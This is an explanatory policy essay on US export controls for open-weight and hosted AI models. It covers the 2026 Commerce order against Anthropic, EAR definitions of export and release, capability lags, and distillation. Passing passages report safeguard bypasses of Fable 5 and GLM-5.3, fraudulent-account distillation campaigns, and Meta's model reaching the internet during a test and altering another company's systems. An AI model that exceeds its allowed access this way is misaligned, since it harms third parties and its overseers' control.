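Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint here is a person or thing that users depend on after they have the weights, or could depend on before they get them.

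The developer is the most obvious point of control, but only until it publishes the weights. After that, a large model still needs chips to run, and those remain under the EAR. Later improvements are also controllable in principle, because a company that trains an open model further and keeps the result to itself holds unpublished weights.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also proposes enforcing restrictions through the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them. Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all remove a dangerous model if American law requires it. Determined users would still find copies, but MacCarthy compares this with gun bans and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people violate them. Ordinary companies would not want to build products on an illegal model.

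The LLaMA takedowns suggest that a ban would stop only respectable users. It would also have little effect in China, where Alibaba runs its own site for sharing models. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign servers and wants the United States and China to cooperate. Cooperation would hardly help keep a model from China, but it might reduce the number of criminals who use it.

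Regulators could also require developers to identify who downloads a model. Just Security objects that this would end open access without doing much about foreign risks. The model would also no longer count as published under the definition in section 734.7, because only approved users could get the file.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether any of these controls is worth its cost depends on what foreigners can already get. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published a recent estimate on 3 December. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. If O(t) is the best score of any open model on day t, and F(s) is the best score of any publicly available closed model on day s, then

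lag on day t = t − (the first day s on which F(s) ≥ O(t))

The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The method slightly understates the lag because it matches each open model to the first closed model that equalled or beat it, even if the closed one was somewhat better. Laboratories may also have had private models at these levels earlier.

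Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark is useful only for a limited time. A test that was hard in 2024 cannot separate the best models of 2026. It therefore helps to compare several measures.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimates that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also reports an average gap of about four months on a general index from the research group Epoch AI.

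In computer hacking the gap has been wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's index of cyber ability, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported the result in October. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model up to five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

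| Source | What it measures | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

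AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its latest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

Mythos 5 is one of the two models covered by the June order to Anthropic. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. This can hardly have been true of open models in June, when AISI put them several months behind. The argument was much stronger by November, when anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests.

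Requiring a licence to publish Ergo would withhold little from a Chinese company that can already download Kimi, unless Ergo is better at something the general score does not measure. Keeping the best closed weights secret protects a lead of perhaps three to seven months, which is short but may matter to a rival army or AI developer. It also gives network defenders some time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards.

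### The policy dispute

In 2024 the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict the models, according to DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses 'open' AI models*. In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies campaigned against these restrictions. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

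The economic case for not restricting open weights is fairly strong. Companies can adapt an open model to their own work, keep their data on their own machines, and go on using the model after its developer stops supporting it. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In the July tests, AISI compared the cost of two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These were hacking tasks, however, so criminals can also benefit from the lower cost.

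Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Outsiders with the weights can test what a model does, but they often cannot find out why it learned to do it. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that an AI system has many parts, such as training data, source code and operating records, and that a developer can open some while closing others. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

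Many supporters of open models now worry most about China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and calls for the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Sharma compares free Chinese models with Huawei's telecom business, in which a cheap product leads customers to buy related products and services. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can't determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere build on open releases. The telecom comparison is limited because Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cannot switch off a model that a Brazilian bank has already downloaded, though the bank might still come to depend on Chinese updates and cloud services.

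The strongest argument for restricting publication is that nobody can undo a release. A company that finds criminals using its hosted model can ban them or withdraw the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past this Chinese model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

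MacCarthy wants the government to include open models in its voluntary safety reviews, which apparently exclude them. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less thoroughly than version 1.1, which Meta can still switch off.

Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test what is left, which would show them what the release makes available. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to critics who say such review is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, but this understates how much a provider can do by monitoring its users.

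A review is also a much smaller burden than a licence, because it might delay a release by some weeks, whereas a refused licence would stop it. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is the best reason to restrict an open release, but would require extraordinary evidence to block one. That evidence would have to include how much danger the model adds beyond the models already available. A new American model would add very little if it were weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro at everything dangerous, but might add a great deal if it were clearly better at designing pathogens.

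All of this assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, which is partly up to their government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing restricts future releases, foreign users will keep the models they have, but those models will fall further behind each month, and an American decision to publish or withhold a model will matter more.

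## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a hosted model, the model might run on a computer in Virginia, so that only the question and the answer cross the border. For years, the Commerce Department told companies that foreigners could use American computers and software this way without a licence. But in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

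### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines two kinds of export that matter here. The ordinary kind occurs when someone ships or transmits an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email. A deemed export occurs when someone inside the United States releases or transfers technology or source code to a foreign person. This counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States.

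The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Suppose the Ohio maker of milling machines hires an engineer from India. It is a deemed export to India if the engineer reads the source code of the machine's control program, but not if the engineer only runs the compiled program on the shop floor. The exclusion does not cover sending object code abroad, so emailing the compiled program to Mumbai would be an ordinary export.

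Whether using a hosted model counts as an export depends largely on the meaning of "release." The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspections that reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of either. When BIS adopted this wording in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough. It also said that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because such access "by definition, does not reveal technology or software." Some commenters wanted the text to say that an inspection must "actually" reveal something, but BIS left the word out because it thought the intent was already clear.

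The 2016 rule also requires anyone who gives a foreigner a password or decryption key, knowing that it will release controlled technology, to get the same permission they would need to hand over the technology itself. A customer's login to an AI service seems different, because it lets the customer send questions to the model but not access its weights.

BIS said in the same document that the EAR do not control services as such. It named exceptions for Americans who help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and for people who service an item involved in a violation.

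### The cloud opinions

BIS had already applied this reasoning to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about particular facts. In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider would be exporting if it also sent controlled software or unpublished manuals on how to use the system. If a customer produced controlled data on the rented computers and then sent the data abroad, the provider would not be the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit.

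BIS also told the company that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. Providers only had to avoid knowingly helping with certain weapons.

According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS concluded in the 2011 opinion that a cloud company needs no deemed export licences for its own foreign IT workers who can see customers' controlled data on its network. This conclusion followed from the earlier finding that the cloud company is not the exporter of that data.

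*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the BIS opinion closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It concerned an online store whose customers used programs, with all their features, without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. This held even when foreign governments used some of the more tightly controlled encryption programs. BIS added, without explanation, that there "may be export of technology in this context."

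Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticized this reasoning as literalist, because someone abroad can use Adobe Photoshop on an American server exactly as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight lag. This is a good objection if a control is meant to deny foreigners the benefit of a program. But the provider can close a hosted account the day it discovers who the customer is, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

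The opinions have limited legal weight. Latham & Watkins point out that BIS wrote them for specific facts and did not mean them to be a complete set of rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also bars anyone from relying on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Companies have still relied on the three letters. The letters were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

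### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a version for the general public with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"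 for failure to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It shut off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. A payment card or an email address does not show citizenship, and under the 2009 opinion cloud providers did not have to ask about it. Tech Policy Press notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

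### Two accounts of the danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

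In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

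Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that outside testers and the government had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release without finding a bypass that worked broadly. Anthropic conceded that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any provider, but argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new models if officials applied it to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

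Some of these claims are compatible, because a company can refuse a request to withdraw a product even when the flaw behind the request is minor. Sacks's claim that the government asked first has some support. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The evidence that weaker models could do the same things comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

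Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the government was acting on a grudge. But the report came from Amazon, which had a large stake in Anthropic and little reason to invent a problem.

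### How the controls ended

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond Commerce's statutory authority. The case was still open on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June in a new letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove says the list has more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

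Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and restored access the next day, after an interruption of about 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, the final letter includes commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity.

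Anthropic said that, as part of the bargain, it had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the improved safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong," though this does not show how weak the original ones were. Anthropic promised to let the government test its leading models before release, share information about bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

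Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if it decides that Anthropic has broken its commitments. The letter, which binds only Anthropic, contains no criteria for such a decision and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

The nearest thing to a general process is an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and gave security officials 60 days to write classified tests for deciding which models are covered. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6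 to a short list of approved partners, the same day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. A developer that stays out of such an arrangement risks a letter like Anthropic's. Kessler also said he expected more rules on releases.

### Whether the model itself is a controlled item

The June order was lawful only if the models were items under the EAR, letting a foreigner use one was an export, and Commerce had the power to require a licence. Lutnick cited two such powers, and either would be enough if access were an export.

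Nearly everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, and a file of unpublished weights is surely either software or technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology, since the AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights. Technology also has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

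Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have answered that Fable was available widely enough to count as published. That answer seems weak, since a hosted model does not count as published.

How weights are classified affects whether Anthropic needs a licence to let foreign staff work on them in the United States. If weights are technology, as BIS decided in January 2025, then showing them to a German engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export to Germany. If they are software in a form that only machines can read, they resemble object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover. Anthropic could then let the engineer work on the weights in San Francisco without a licence, but would still need one to send the weights to Berlin.

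The 2011 opinion would not have applied to the engineer, because it concerned IT workers who might see a customer's data, whereas Anthropic's engineers work on the company's own weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein warns that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, and would make it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. The 26 June exemption removed this difficulty for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5.

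### Whether access is a release

The case against Commerce is strongest for ordinary users. A customer of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. Under the 2016 explanation, a release has to reveal the controlled technology, and a conversation with a model does not reveal how it works. For users abroad, the answers leave the country but the model stays on its server. BIS reasoned the same way about cloud software in 2014.

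Commerce could reply that the 2014 opinion left room for an export of technology, and that a foreign adversary wants a model's abilities. Tech Policy Press similarly describes hosted models as providing access to capability across a border without possession of the technology. This is a sensible description of the danger but a much less convincing reading of the regulation. The regulation refers to revealing technology, and BIS had told companies that merely being able to access it was not enough. An agency may depart from an advisory letter, but it must normally follow a regulation until it amends the text.

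Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. If a foreign developer can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review anticipates this argument and responds with an analogy to object code. The rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of extraction should not make access to a hosted model a release.

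The comparison helps only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. But the argument from distillation has other problems. Distillation produces a new model with some of the original's abilities without revealing the original weights, and it takes a great many queries. At most, the argument would justify treating those queries as a release, so it gives no reason to require a licence for a Canadian who asks a model to summarize a contract.

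### Single answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests another approach for Commerce, which avoids most of these difficulties. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer that contained such information might itself be technology. Commerce would then not need to argue about what counts as a release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

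The theory plausibly covers a few answers, but not most. To be controlled under the EAR, technology has to be peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance, and general programming advice is not. Published information is exempt. The 2017 exemption for vulnerability reports would also often cover an answer that explains a flaw to the people who have to fix it.

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Likely treatment under the EAR |
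|---|---|---|
| Anthropic emails the weights to a laboratory in Kenya | The weights | Export |
| A German engineer studies the weights in San Francisco | The contents of the weights | Deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are object code |
| A Canadian in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract | A summary | No export of the model, on the reasoning of the 2014 opinion |
| A user abroad obtains unpublished instructions for producing a listed missile part | The instructions | Probably an export of technology |

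Whether each of these exports would need a licence depends on the item and the country, as it does for a machine tool.

Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items they would serve. It also points out that answers not yet requested are at most potential access. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would need further justification. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. If the filters worked, this theory would support a rule covering only certain answers.

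### Whether the rules reach every foreigner

Section 744.22 of the EAR, one of the two powers cited in the letter, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But no one had used the section before to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

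The wide reading has some merit. The section is about diversion, which usually runs through third countries. SAP's Iranian customers, for example, bought through fronts in Turkey and Malaysia. An account with an AI company is easier to lend than a machine tool, and a rule that covered only people in China would not have covered a Chinese agency with an account in Singapore.

This is less clearly relevant to Anthropic's own employees, or to the foreign staff of an American company that runs a power grid. Lutnick exempted both groups from the Mythos 5 restrictions two weeks later, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption suggests that a narrower order was possible, though it does not prove that the first was too broad, because Anthropic had made changes by then.

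The other power comes from ECRA, which allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters quoted an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, wrote that ECRA requires Commerce to consult other agencies and notify the public before identifying an emerging technology. They asked whether Commerce had done so for the two models.

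Kessler's testimony a month later answered part of the question. There had been no interagency review, and Kessler said is-informed letters do not need one. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not obviously meet the requirement the members had cited. The word "interim" slightly supports the government's position, since a temporary control would be of little use if officials had to complete a long procedure first. Even so, the power to control exports of an emerging technology does not make using a hosted model an export.

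The government could also have used sanctions law, which can restrict services directly, as Treasury's sanctions on Russia already do for some cloud services. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would have worked here, because the underlying statute protects "informational materials" and Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish an entry in its temporary series describing the abilities that worry it. Other developers could then tell whether their own models qualified. A published entry would be a clear improvement on private letters, but it would not address whether access is an export.

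The order had a fairly strong legal basis where foreign persons could obtain or study the weights, but a weak one for customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected. It still worked, because a company that has 90 minutes to decide and faces criminal penalties will usually comply before disputing an order.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce the power that the order seems to rely on. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities ECRA controls, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could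 pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The sponsors were mostly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips, but the definition would also fit a hosted model fairly well. The weights are an item on an American server, the customer in Toronto uses them over the internet, and the Secretary could find a serious risk. The French student in Boston would fit too, if the server were in Virginia. The definition covers any foreign person, although one supporter told the House that the bill concerned people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

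The bill would not itself require anybody to get a licence. BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, users and purposes covered, and keep the relevant committees of Congress informed. Oddly, the bill does not amend the section of ECRA on emerging technologies. If it became law as it stands, BIS would clearly have the power to regulate remote access in general, but lawyers could still argue about whether BIS's interim controls extended to remote access.

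What the bill implies about the law in June 2026 depends on how much weight one gives its supporters' statements. Its author, Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access of items." Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone remotely trains a model on American chips. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used against Anthropic.

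The bill is useful but not conclusive evidence that existing law does not cover remote access. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and legislators sometimes write a new statute to remove doubt about an old one. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. BIS's own statements between 2009 and 2016 are stronger evidence, and the bill's supporters read the law the same way BIS did.

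The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but that version stalled in the Senate. The companion bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in December 2025. When the Anthropic order came in June, Congress Docket's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), still showed no action on the House bill after 13 January.

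## Capability that leaves by imitation or theft

Licence rules govern transfers that somebody chooses to make, such as Cadence's supply of a listed university or Anthropic's release of Fable 5. But a foreign developer can also acquire an American model's abilities without any American company deciding to transfer them. It can use distillation, which means questioning the model and building its own imitation by training on the answers. It can also steal the original weights or the secret methods behind them.

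### What a student model learns

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Asked to complete "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and everything else 2 percent. In the technique that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model sees all these numbers and learns to reproduce them. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces

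loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original technique does not work on a hosted model, because a customer usually gets only the chosen word. People now use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which the developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to produce similar ones.

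Each answer therefore carries much less information, which is one reason the number of answers matters. A student could estimate the 8 percent for Sydney only to within about 3 percentage points from 100 answers, and to within about 0.3 from 10,000. A developer would rarely repeat one question that often, but it still needs many answers because a student imitates best on the kinds of task it has seen. For example, a thousand answers about spreadsheets would do little to help it repair a program.

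The student does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training code. Interconnects adds that answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, and that finding out why takes research. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success, also has to run mostly on the student's own attempts. A company without a good training operation could not do much with a large collection of Claude's answers.

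The student may not learn the teacher's safeguards either. If a developer collects only useful answers, its student sees no examples of refusal.

The most valuable outputs are the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which providers now tend to hide or summarize. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Withholding the full reasoning helps, though 71.8 percent is still a respectable score. How much of that score came from Claude depends on what the student could do before training.

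### What the developers found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations over 11 days in February 2026, according to Bouchard (2026). OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was free-riding on American models. Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts that targeted its Gemini model's reasoning.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Asia Times, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to two senators, alleging a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and used nearly 25,000 accounts.

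The last column of the table applies Interconnects' guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |
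| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 290 to 720 billion |

Anthropic said it had identified the three companies in the February report with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

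These claims are specific, and Anthropic would risk embarrassment if it had invented them. But it published its conclusions without the logs, competes with the companies it accused, and campaigns for tighter export controls. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that laboratories use fraudulent accounts for ordinary daily work as well as for distillation, so the number of exchanges is an upper limit on the training data obtained from those accounts.

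The US government has since backed the accusations in general terms. An April White House memorandum, NSTM-4, referred to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, conceded that the public debate had rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that outsiders could not tell how central distillation was to any one Chinese laboratory.

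### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic wrote in February that these laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rested on extracted capabilities.

When the first accusations appeared, Interconnects concluded that distillation was a useful substitute for scarce chips but not a crucial cause of the Chinese laboratories' success. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect a major model noticeably, though Moonshot's and MiniMax's were enough to matter. For comparison, the developers of the American open model Olmo 3, who include Interconnects' author, used 20 billion tokens of this kind of training data and thought ten times as much would be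 reasonable. The Chinese laboratories also had strong engineers and good systems for reinforcement learning.

By October the scale of distillation looked larger. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, several times what Interconnects had estimated in February. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent. These defences included limits on access to Claude's reasoning and a filter that, according to 许, wrongly blocked fewer than one request in a thousand.

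If distillation was a large part of Chinese progress, these defences should slow the next models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that stronger safeguards had partly held up GLM-5.5, the next large model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu). Z.AI had planned to release it in November. The same person expected the new American limits on overseas computing to delay it further, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

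Chinese laboratories continued to release other models. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing smaller model, that same week. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it was only 64 days behind the closed models. Both may have been trained on data from before the defences took effect. The evidence so far fits the view that distillation shortens China's lag, especially in coding and tool use, but would not have produced these models without a capable laboratory. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

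### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the model was good enough to set off a fall in American technology shares. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform designed to avoid detection. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

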